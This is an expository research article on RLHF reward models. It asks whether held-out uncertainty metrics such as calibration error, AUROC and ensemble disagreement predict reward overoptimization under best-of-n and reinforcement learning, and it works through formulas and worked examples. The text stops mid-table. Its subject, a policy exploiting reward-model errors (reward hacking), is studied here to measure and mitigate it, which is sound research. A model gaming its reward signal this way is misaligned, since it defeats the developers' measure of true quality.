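# Do Held-Out Uncertainty Metrics Predict Reward Overoptimization Under Best-of-n and RL?

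## Reward models, optimization pressure and the question

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a language model's response. Developers train it on human judgements of which of two responses is better. They then use its scores in place of further human judgement, either to pick one response out of several or to train the language model. Training the language model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes RLHF as central to the development of systems such as InstructGPT.

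A reward model's scores contain errors, so a procedure that searches for high scores will also find responses that score well because of an error. Researchers call the result overoptimization or reward hacking. One proposed remedy is to estimate the reward model's uncertainty and discount high scores where the uncertainty is large. Researchers usually check these estimates on held-out data, meaning labelled comparisons that were neither used in training nor produced by optimizing against the model. Whether a good result on that check means less reward hacking later is an open question, and it has several parts that are easy to confuse.

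### Training on comparisons

An annotator reads a prompt x and two responses and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these marks to scores. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ is the other one. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

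Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt does not affect training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that if several reward models' scores are offset by different constants, the minimum or median of their scores for a response is meaningless. They fix this by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

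The label also discards information. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a 51% preference and a 99% preference get the same label, which harms calibration (the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies).

### Two ways of optimizing against the score

Best-of-n is the simpler method and leaves the language model, or policy, unchanged. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

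Reinforcement learning does change the policy. The usual objective is to find the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting policy and the KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they part; with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The exact solution gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). So at β = 1 a one-point lead in score multiplies a response's relative probability by about 2.7, and at β = 0.1 by about 22,000. Any one-point error in the score gets the same multiplier. In practice, algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) approach this solution through many small updates.

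The KL term keeps the policy near its starting point, where the reward model is presumably more reliable. It does not correct the reward model's errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues observe, and it also limits changes that would be real improvements.

KL divergence also measures how much optimization has taken place. For best-of-n, papers long treated the formula log n − (n−1)/n as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. The bound is about 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000, so KL grows slowly with n. They show that the bound can be loose with the example of a model that has two equally likely outputs. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns the better output almost every time, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats), but the formula keeps rising. The bound is nearly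 exact when each response is so improbable that the n samples rarely contain a repeat, which is roughly true of long free-form text.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same degree of optimization, and they advise against comparing the two methods by KL. The methods looked much more alike when plotted against the reward model's own score.

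### What overoptimization is and how studies measure it

Overoptimization is the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward, the quality that the score is supposed to track, stalls or falls. Nobody observes the true reward directly. Gao and colleagues let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human annotators and trained smaller reward models on its labels, which allowed them to plot both scores as optimization went on. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold score with

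- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n,
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. A little calculus gives the quantities of interest. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), reaches a height of a²/(4b), and is back at the level of the starting policy by d = a/b. A more robust reward model has a smaller b, so its peak is both higher and later.

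A study can use such curves to report the peak true reward, the KL at which it occurs, and the drop from the peak to the end of the run. Many studies also report the gap between the reward model's score and the true reward, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a sign of how far optimization has exploited the reward model. These measures can conflict. The drop depends on when the experimenters stopped the run, since a run that ends before the peak shows no drop regardless of the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues also object to using a single training run to measure the trade-off between KL and reward, because a policy taken partway through training may not be the best one available at that KL. They instead train a separate policy to near convergence for each penalty strength.

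How much optimization can a reward model take before the peak? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tie the answer to the amount of preference data. In an idealized setting where the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, they prove that no policy can gain more than

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

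over the starting policy. K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons and p the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof covers noisy Bradley-Terry labels as well as perfect ones. The KL budget worth spending therefore grows with the logarithm of the data, and each further nat calls for nearly three times as many comparisons. The bound limits the gain and does not by itself force the true reward down past that budget, but the authors do warn that a larger one risks overoptimization. In their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the same functional form explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

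### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model can be uncertain for largely unrelated reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data and shrinks with more of it. It arises because many parameter settings fit the training comparisons equally well but score other responses differently. Uncertainty can also come from label noise. If two responses are equally good, annotators will split, and 50% is the right probability however much data there is. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) drew this distinction in *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling*, when they suggested that an agent might defer to a human or act cautiously where its reward model is uncertain.

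Preference labels are often noisy. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put typical agreement between annotators at 60% to 75%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives estimated noise rates for public preference datasets from a few per cent (3.58% for HelpSteer) to nearly 50%. Much of this may not really be noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted annotator disagreements by cause and traced most of them to factors such as underspecified tasks and differing tastes in style.

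For reward hacking, epistemic uncertainty matters more, at least in principle. A reward model may give a high score to a response unlike anything in its training data, based on very little evidence. A warning would be useful in that case, but not when the model gives each of two equally good responses a 50% chance of being preferred.

### Where the estimates come from and how optimizers use them

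Most uncertainty estimates come from an ensemble of reward models trained with different random seeds, with their disagreement on a response as the measure of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread of scores from one network by switching off random parts of it on repeated passes. A Bayesian last layer computes a probability distribution over the weights of the final scoring layer and keeps the rest of the network fixed. Other reward models output a variance alongside the score. *RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, classifies these variances as estimates of label noise rather than epistemic uncertainty.

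An optimizer can use an uncertainty estimate to replace the plain score with a more cautious one. Coste and colleagues tested the minimum over the ensemble's members and the mean minus λ times the variance. A lower confidence bound subtracts c times the standard deviation, or c times any other uncertainty estimate on the same scale as the score. The table applies each rule to three responses with invented scores from five reward models.

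| Rule | A: 1.8, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.2 | B: 4, 4, 3, 3, −1 | C: 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Minimum | 1.80 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| Mean − λ · variance (λ = 0.5) | 1.99 | 0.88 | 4.00 |
| Mean − c · standard deviation (c = 1) | 1.87 | 0.75 | 4.00 |

The plain mean ranks B above A, but all the cautious rules reverse that order because one of the five models scored B very low. Response C ranks first under every rule. If C is a bad response that all five models overrate, making the rules more cautious will not correct this shared error.

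Hahami and colleagues derive the first three rules from one expression, −β · log E[e^(−r/β)], where the average runs over the plausible scores of a response. The expression gives the mean when β is very large and the minimum when β is very small. If the plausible scores follow a normal distribution, it equals exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The derivation takes the distribution of scores as given, and they note that the variance term is useful only if it tracks true epistemic uncertainty. Even the variance is hard to estimate with a small ensemble. They put the relative error of the estimate at about 71% for five members.

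### Three claims

The case for using uncertainty estimates to defend against reward hacking rests on three claims, about prediction, detection and mitigation. Each claim needs different evidence.

If held-out uncertainty metrics predict overoptimization, reward models that score better on them should suffer less hacking. Testing this requires many reward models, the same optimization procedure run against each, and a measure of true reward afterwards. The sample size is the number of reward models, not the number of comparisons used to score each one. Accuracy is an obvious confounder, since a more capable model may both have better uncertainty scores and suffer less hacking. Ordinary best-of-n never uses the uncertainty estimate, so if a well-calibrated model does better there, the cause must be some other property that correlates with good calibration.

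Detection is the claim that the uncertainty estimate is high on the responses that optimization selects by mistake. It can be tested on a single reward model, but the test requires optimized outputs whose quality has been judged independently, to show whether overrated outputs have higher uncertainty estimates than accurately scored ones. Ordinary held-out comparisons may contain hardly any such overrated outputs.

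The mitigation claim is that penalizing uncertainty reduces hacking. A simple way to test it is to compare two runs against the same reward model, one with the penalty and one without. A higher true reward in the penalized run is good evidence that the penalty helped, but weaker evidence about why. Almost any penalty slows the policy's drift from its starting point, so a stronger KL term or an earlier stop might have worked as well. A careful study would include both as controls.

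Mitigation, detection and prediction each need their own evidence. A penalty can slow optimization even when the uncertainty estimate is uninformative, so mitigation does not establish detection. Detection does not guarantee mitigation either, because adding the penalty to the objective favors responses with both high reward and low estimated uncertainty, and their errors may differ from the ones the estimate caught before. Prediction also requires evidence that the estimate with the better held-out score would have worked better under optimization, which neither result provides.

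In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to output a range of plausible scores, adjust the width of that range on held-out data, and give less weight to uncertain responses during reinforcement learning. They report better calibration and less reward hacking, but these results alone don't show that better calibration reduced the hacking. Their guarantee that the range will contain the true reward as often as promised assumes that the held-out examples and the policy's new responses are exchangeable, roughly that they come from the same source. This assumption is least likely to hold when the policy drifts into responses unlike the training data, and their explanation of reward hacking starts with that drift.

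*RewardUQ*, by contrast, scores uncertainty methods only on held-out comparisons. It deliberately excludes reinforcement learning, on the grounds that the training loop adds confounding variables. It therefore provides the held-out scores needed to test whether such metrics predict overoptimization, but not the measurements of overoptimization itself, which are harder to obtain.

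## How uncertainty estimates score on held-out data

A reward model's probabilities can be accurate on average without indicating which judgments are wrong. Researchers therefore measure calibration and error detection separately, and a good score on one implies little about the other.

### Calibration

If a well-calibrated reward model is 80% confident in each of 100 choices, about 80 of them will be right. The usual measure of departure from this ideal is the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it by sorting N predictions into equal-width bins by confidence, often ten of them, and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy:

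ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/N) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − mean confidence(Bₘ)|,

where Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m. Zero is a perfect score. Because the formula compares averages, overconfidence on some pairs can cancel underconfidence on others in the same bin.

If a preference dataset always lists the preferred response first, the first response wins 100% of the time in every bin, whatever the model predicted. *RewardUQ* avoids this by entering every pair twice, once in each order. Another solution is to bin by the model's confidence in the response it scores higher, which is always between 0.5 and 1. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), a study of reward learning for control tasks, stores the preferred item second in every pair, so its plots of accuracy against confidence cover only half the probability range.

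Some reward models also give an interval around each score. *RewardUQ* sets the ends of the interval at r − β·u and r + β·u, where u is the uncertainty estimate and β a scaling factor. The intervals of two responses then give a lower and an upper bound on the probability that y₁ is better than y₂:

- lower bound = σ(r_low(y₁) − r_high(y₂)),
- upper bound = σ(r_high(y₁) − r_low(y₂)).

With scores of 1.5 and 0.5 and intervals of ±0.4, the central estimate is 73% and the bounds are 55% and 86%. The paper's expected bound calibration error (EBCE) groups predictions by their lower bound and counts only the bins where the bound is higher than the observed frequency:

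EBCE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/N) · max(mean lower bound(Bₘ) − observed frequency(Bₘ), 0).

Upper bounds don't need a separate score, since swapping the two responses turns one kind of bound into the other. However, EBCE does not penalize wide intervals. If a model's intervals are so wide that every lower bound is close to zero, its EBCE will be almost perfect even though the intervals are useless.

### Error detection

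The standard measure of error detection is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct prediction has higher confidence than every wrong one. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), which tests uncertainty estimates for audio language models, also plots how accuracy changes as one discards the most uncertain predictions.

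The following table compares two invented reward models on 100 pairs each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.7 on all 100 pairs | 0.9 on 50 pairs, 0.5 on 50 pairs |
| Correct predictions | 70 | 45 + 25 = 70 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy on the more confident half | 70% | 90% |

Both models are perfectly calibrated and equally accurate. A gives every prediction the same confidence, so its confidence cannot separate correct predictions from errors, and its AUROC is 0.5. B has 70 correct predictions and 30 errors, which form 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one correct prediction and one error. The correct prediction has higher confidence in 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs, and the two tie in 45 × 5 + 25 × 25 = 850. Each tie counts as half, so B's AUROC is (1,125 + 425)/2,100, or about 0.74.

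A model can also be good at detecting errors but badly calibrated. If B's confidences were 0.99 and 0.6 instead, its ECE would rise to 0.095 but its AUROC would not change, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) illustrates this with two simulated models whose confidences differ only by a shift. Temperature scaling, a common fix for miscalibration that divides all of a model's scores by one constant, therefore cannot improve error detection on preference pairs or change which response best-of-n returns. Temperature scaling matters more where a procedure uses the probability itself, as in some experiments with process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution.

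Methods that improve calibration during training can make error detection worse. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested several of them on image classifiers. For one network on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, AUROC fell from 90.8% to 81.9% with label smoothing, which trains on slightly softened labels, and to 86.9% with mixup, which trains on blends of images. A third method, focal loss, made almost no difference. They explain that these methods often reduce overconfidence just by matching average confidence to accuracy, which can leave correct and wrong predictions harder to tell apart. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports similar harm on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset. However, *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) argues that calibration can help detect errors in certain tasks with the right technique. None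 of this work involved reward models, but it is a reason not to treat ECE as a proxy for error detection.

AUROC can't distinguish a model's epistemic uncertainty from noise in the labels. Model B was wrong on 25 of its 50 toss-up pairs. The responses in those pairs may have been equally good, in which case no reward model could have done better and B's AUROC of 0.74 measures how well it recognizes ties. Or B may not have learned to judge them, which would be epistemic uncertainty but would give the same AUROC.

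A rank correlation between uncertainty and error can tell these cases apart, provided that the error is the distance between the model's probability and the true one. Spearman's coefficient, in the absence of ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σᵢ dᵢ² / (N(N² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between case i's rank by uncertainty and its rank by error. It is 1 if the two orders are the same and near 0 if they are unrelated. The difficulty is that ordinary preference data contain a single label per pair and no true probability.

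### Confident errors

An uncertainty penalty barely lowers the score of a response that the reward model overrates with high confidence. *RewardUQ* therefore counts confident errors. It defines a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. The confident-but-wrong rate, CF, is the share of all pairs with a confident but wrong prediction, and CT is the share with a confident and correct one. In the earlier example with scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the prediction is confident with intervals of ±0.4 but not with intervals of ±0.6.

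The paper combines these rates with the accuracy w in a ranking score:

RS = CT / (w + α(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + α·w).

The score is the share of correct predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident when α = 0, and CT − CF when α = 1. The paper uses α = 0.2 as a compromise.

Suppose model A's intervals never overlap and model B's overlap only on its toss-up pairs. CF is then 30% for A and 5% for B. A makes six times as many confident errors as B, but it also makes more confident correct predictions, so both models score 0.40 at α = 1. Lower values of α separate them, with A scoring 0.24 and B 0.48 at α = 0.2, and A scoring 0 and B 0.48 at α = 0.

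CF and the ranking score also depend on the scaling factor β, which was 2 for two of the methods and 0.5 for another. If β is large enough, no prediction counts as confident and CF drops to zero. Multiplying every uncertainty estimate by the same number doesn't change AUROC or rank correlation.

Pan and colleagues instead rank test responses by estimated uncertainty, keep the most certain half, and measure how far the predicted ratings are from the true ones. Their method had the lowest error on all three of their datasets. On UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset, its mean squared error was 0.38, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary ensemble and 1.48 for a model without uncertainty estimates, which was scored on a random half of the responses.

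Scores on this metric are hard to compare across methods because each method selects its own half of the data. On the HelpSteer dataset, the ensemble had a lower squared error than TorchNaut, a rival method (0.433 against 0.499), but explained less of the variance (R² of 0.395 against 0.527). The true ratings must have varied less within the ensemble's half, which made them easier to predict. Pan and colleagues also report only held-out results. They claim in their abstract that their method reduces reward hacking, but they present no reinforcement learning results and leave broader tests of that kind to future work.

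### Ensemble disagreement and error in summarization

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) directly tests whether disagreement tracks error, using human comparisons of machine-written summaries. It uses 92,858 comparisons of Reddit post summaries for training and 50,719 for testing, plus 2,284 comparisons of news summaries to test on unfamiliar material.

Each member of their ensembles started as a copy of the same pretrained language model, with between 117 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They gave each copy a randomly initialized final layer and then trained the whole network on the comparisons. They also used bootstrapping, giving every comparison a weight of either 2 or 0 with equal probability for each member, so each member learned from a different random half of the data.

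The ensemble's combined predictions were well calibrated, and calibration improved with larger models and more data. But reward models trained on the full dataset agreed with the human label on only 61% to 65% of the Reddit test comparisons.

Gleave and Irving then tested the uncertainty estimates in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which comparisons humans should label. At each step, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and requested a label for the one that seemed most informative, up to 4,096 labels. One version chose the comparison with the least confident prediction, and another chose the one with the most disagreement between ensemble members. A third followed the preferences of a randomly chosen member. None did significantly better than choosing comparisons at random.

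This alone does not show that the uncertainty estimates were bad, because the rule for choosing comparisons could have been at fault, or all the comparisons could have been about equally informative. To find out, they trained an "oracle" reward model on the full human dataset and used it in place of the human labelers. They then trained new ensembles on a subset of the data, with labels drawn at random according to the oracle's probabilities. Because they now knew the true probability for every pair, they could measure the ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's. If both give a response a 60% chance of winning, the error is zero, even though the label will go the other way 40% of the time.

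The ensemble was well calibrated, but disagreement among its members was a poor indicator of where it made errors. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 for ensembles of three and at most 0.36, with 42 members. Disagreement explained at most 13% of the variance in error, according to the paper's calculation. Larger models did modestly better, and bootstrapping made no significant difference.

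They suspect the members were too similar because all started from the same pretrained model. Training from a pretrained model works well with little data because the trained model stays close to its starting point, but this also limits how much the members can disagree. They did not test this explanation, which would have required ensembles built on several separately pretrained models, but they suggest trying that. They also speculate from the upward trend that thousands of members might be enough.

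The result may not generalize far. It covers a single task, and Gleave and Irving note that a similar method had helped in about three quarters of the simulated robotics and Atari tasks in earlier work. The oracle is also another reward model, so any mistake it shares with the ensemble counts as zero error. That would make it hard to infer the true correlation with human judgment from 0.36, and the shared mistakes may be the important ones for reward hacking.

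### Arbitrary constants in the scores

Measured disagreement can also be too large, because the arbitrary constants that Eisenstein and colleagues warned about distort the standard deviation of an ensemble's scores as well as the minimum and median.

Suppose that three reward models all put response y₁ one point above response y₂, but with different constants:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Standard deviation |
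|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | −2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| y₂ | −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| y₁ after centering | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| y₂ after centering | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Every model gives y₁ the same 73% chance of being better, but the standard deviation of their scores is 3, and intervals based on it overlap almost entirely. Using this standard deviation as an uncertainty penalty would penalize an arbitrary result of training. It may also hide real disagreement, because a spread of 3 present in every response is much larger than a difference of a few tenths between responses.

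Eisenstein and colleagues' remedy, centering, adds γ · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² to the training loss of each ensemble member. The table shows the ideal case, in which the two scores add up to zero. *RewardUQ* calls centering a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. But its own search over settings selected γ = 0 for some of the ensembles, so centering can't always have had a large effect on the paper's metrics.

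Another way around the problem is to measure disagreement about probabilities instead of scores. Gleave and Irving used the variance of the members' probabilities that the first summary would win. The constants cancel out of each member's probability, so they cannot explain the weak correlation. But a penalty in best-of-n or reinforcement learning usually needs an uncertainty estimate for a single response, where the constants do matter.

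### A comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating uncertainty:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks that share the frozen internal representation of one language model;
- an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of added weights that modify all the layers of the model;
- Monte Carlo dropout with 20 random masks, on a model whose reward comes from how much training has changed the probability of a response;
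- a Bayesian last layer on a frozen language model.

These methods start from general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapters and dropout were tested only up to 4 billion parameters because of the cost. The training data came from three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. The chosen settings had the best ranking score among those that kept ECE within 0.05 and EBCE within 0.01 on a validation split of UltraFeedback. The final results are on RewardBench, a separate benchmark that covers chat, safety and reasoning.

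Most of the methods were reasonably calibrated on the held-out data, with an ECE typically below 0.1 and an EBCE below 0.04. The main exception was the ensemble of small networks on the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model, where EBCE rose sharply. The similarity between methods is not too surprising, since the selection procedure had already screened for calibration, but it leaves ECE as little basis for choosing between them.

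No method had the best ranking score in every setting. The Bayesian last layer led in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model often mattered more than the method. The two methods that rely on a frozen language model did much better when that model was a Skywork reward model than when it was a general-purpose model, in which case they did worse than adapters and dropout. Gains from model size tapered off, which the authors attribute to overconfidence in larger models.

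Starting from a Skywork model raised both accuracy and the share of predictions that were confident and correct, so accuracy would confound any attempt to predict overoptimization from these scores.

The authors defend leaving out reinforcement learning by arguing that finding good uncertainty estimates in isolation is a more reliable foundation than resource-intensive end-to-end comparisons. That is sensible if the aim is to compare estimators, but it assumes that the ranking would carry over to optimization. They acknowledge that their ranking score may not capture everything that matters in later use.

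### Held-out splits, shifted benchmarks and optimized outputs

Held-out data can be more or less similar to the training data. A held-out split is a random portion of the same dataset, with the same kinds of prompts, responses and annotators. Guo and colleagues assume this similarity when they recalibrate a network on validation data. A shifted benchmark comes from a different source. *RewardUQ* uses a split of UltraFeedback to choose settings and RewardBench for the results. The news summaries in Gleave and Irving's experiment are also shifted, though apparently only mildly, since the largest model agreed with human labels about as often on them as on the Reddit posts.

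A larger shift can affect calibration in unexpected ways. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tests an English-language reward model for summaries after translating the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

| Translated text | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts only | 70.3% | 10.8% |
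| Responses only | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses did much more damage than translating the prompts, which lowered the calibration error. When LeVine and colleagues corrupted the responses by inserting, deleting and replacing random words, calibration first got worse and then better. With light corruption, accuracy fell faster than confidence. With heavy corruption, confidence dropped closer to accuracy, and the model ended up better calibrated than on the original summaries. They caution that the human labels may no longer be valid for such garbled text. The result still illustrates that ECE doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that guesses at random with 50% confidence in every judgment is perfectly calibrated.

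Shifted benchmarks are therefore a harder test than held-out splits, but neither contains optimized outputs. Translation and random edits make responses unusual without favoring the ones that the reward model overrates, whereas best-of-n and reinforcement learning optimize for high scores. The highest-scoring responses are rare in an ordinary sample. The UltraFeedback validation split has about 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 responses. Even if the policy under test had generated all of them, only about two would be in the top thousandth by score, which is roughly the region that best-of-1,000 selects from.

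A larger benchmark would contain more high-scoring responses, but it would still test every reward model on the same responses. Optimized outputs differ between reward models because they depend on each model's errors.

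## Why a good average score can miss the errors optimization finds

A reward model can do well on a held-out metric and badly on the responses that best-of-n selects, because the highest-scoring responses are rare in held-out data. For best-of-n, a formula shows how large this gap can get.

### The best-of-n identity

Rank all the responses that a policy might give to one prompt by their score. A response's quantile u is the share of the policy's responses that score lower, so the top 1% lies above u = 0.99. If there are no ties, the quantile of a random response is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n responses lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's quantile has density n · u^(n−1). If Q(u) is the mean true reward of responses at quantile u, the expected true reward of best-of-n is

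V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du.

The same formula holds for an average over prompts if Q is averaged too. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to find the n at which true reward peaks, and *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work.

The median quantile of the selected response is 2^(−1/n), which is 0.5 at n = 1, 0.958 at n = 16 and 0.989 at n = 64. At n = 64, then, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1%.

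Gui and colleagues also give the value of one more sample:

V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

An extra response changes the selection only if it beats the current winner. The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the first n responses all lie below u and the new one lies above it. It is largest at u = n/(n+1), so whether another sample helps depends mostly on whether Q is rising or falling near that quantile.

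They prove that V cannot have more turning points than Q. If Q never falls, more samples never hurt, and if Q rises to one peak and then falls, V can have at most one peak. V can have more than one turning point even when the true reward is bounded, contrary to what Khalaf and colleagues state. Suppose responses are bad below the 90th percentile, good from there to the 99.9th, bad from there to the 99.999th, and good above that. Best-of-n then returns a good response 86% of the time at n = 20, 10% at n = 10,000, and almost always at n = 1,000,000.

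### A defect in the top 1%

Suppose a reward model has Q(u) = 0.5 + 0.4u, except that responses in the top 1% of scores have a true reward of 0. Below the top 1%, a higher score reliably means a better response.

| n | Chance that the winner is in the top 1% | V(n) without the defect | V(n) with the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 6% | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.88 | 0.74 |
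| 64 | 47% | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.90 | 0.07 |

The defect lowers the mean true reward by only 0.009, but V peaks at n = 6, and from n = 25 onward best-of-n does worse than picking a response at random.

This defect would barely change held-out metrics. If the test pairs consist of random responses from the same policy, only about 2% of them include a response from the top 1%. The defect can change the ranking only in those pairs, so it can't change rank accuracy or ECE by more than about 0.02. Differences of that size between reward models are easy to overlook.

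Gui and colleagues give a general bound on the harm. If two reward models have the same Q except in the top fraction δ of scores, their values of V(n) differ by at most

(r_max − r_min) · (1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ) ≤ (r_max − r_min) · nδ,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible true rewards. The middle factor, 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, is the chance that the winner comes from the top δ. With a range of 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.427 at n = 64, and the actual loss in the example is 0.426. A defect in the top δ therefore has little effect while n is well below 1/δ.

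A test also can't show what happens to V when n exceeds the number of responses per prompt in its pool. Some other Q would give nearly the same V up to that number, but its V would later fall back to the mean true reward. For example, a V curve that is still rising at n = 256 is no evidence about V at n = 10,000.

Khalaf and colleagues reproduced the pattern with real scores and an artificial true reward. They drew 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt from a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They set the true reward equal to the reward model's score, except among the highest scores, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. As n increased, true reward under best-of-n rose and then fell. They also tried soft best-of-n, which picks among the n responses at random with probabilities that increase with the score. When the reversal affected the top 5% of scores, a well-tuned version achieved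 about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. But their tuning method needs true-reward labels, which are scarce in practice.

### Recalibration does not change the ranking

V(n) depends on the scores only through their ranking of the responses to each prompt. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, even a different one for each prompt, preserves that ranking, so best-of-n returns the same responses.

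If a developer triples the scores of a well-calibrated reward model, a one-point lead becomes a three-point lead, and the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred rises from 73% to 95%. The model is now badly overconfident. Dividing the scores by three restores its calibration, but best-of-n selects the same responses in both cases because their ranking doesn't change. Two reward models can therefore have very different ECEs and identical reward hacking at every n.

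A recalibration that reorders responses could help. In the worked example, replacing every score with the mean true reward at its quantile would move the top 1% to the bottom, and best-of-n would stop selecting it. But fitting that correction requires enough labeled responses at the top to detect the drop in true reward, and a random sample rarely provides them.

### Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the scores

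The optimal policy in reinforcement learning multiplies each response's relative probability by e^(r(x, y)/β). If S(u) is the score at quantile u, the policy's expected true reward is

∫₀¹ Q(u) · e^(S(u)/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(S(u)/β) du.

Best-of-n always weights the quantiles by n · u^(n−1), but here the weights depend on the scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

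Suppose the scores in the worked example are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy draws 10% of its responses from the defective top 1% and has a true reward of 0.77. Multiplying the scores by ten while keeping β the same doesn't change the ranking, but it raises the defective share to 63% and lowers the true reward to 0.33.

Dividing an overconfident model's scores by a constant improves its ECE but also weakens the optimization, as raising β would. A run with the recalibrated model may therefore show less hacking for that reason. A fair comparison would divide β by the same constant, which would leave the optimal policy unchanged.

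Best-of-n and reinforcement learning are almost equivalent when scores are uniformly distributed. Khalaf and colleagues show that if n is one plus a Poisson random variable, the KL divergence of best-of-n is within 0.007 nats of that of the optimal policy with the same average score. Replacing raw scores with within-prompt quantiles before reinforcement learning would therefore make it behave much like best-of-n, and monotone recalibration would have no effect.

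Training may not reach the optimal policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyzes policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, and finds that a bad response can do harm even if it doesn't have the highest score. If its score is above the policy's current average but below that of the best response, training may move the policy toward it and stall there. This slows improvement in true reward but doesn't change the final optimum.

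### How the distribution of errors matters

Whether Q falls at the highest scores depends on the errors in those scores. Gui and colleagues study the case where a score is the true reward plus an error, and the true reward has upper and lower limits.

| Errors | Main assumption | True reward at extreme scores | Best-of-n as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
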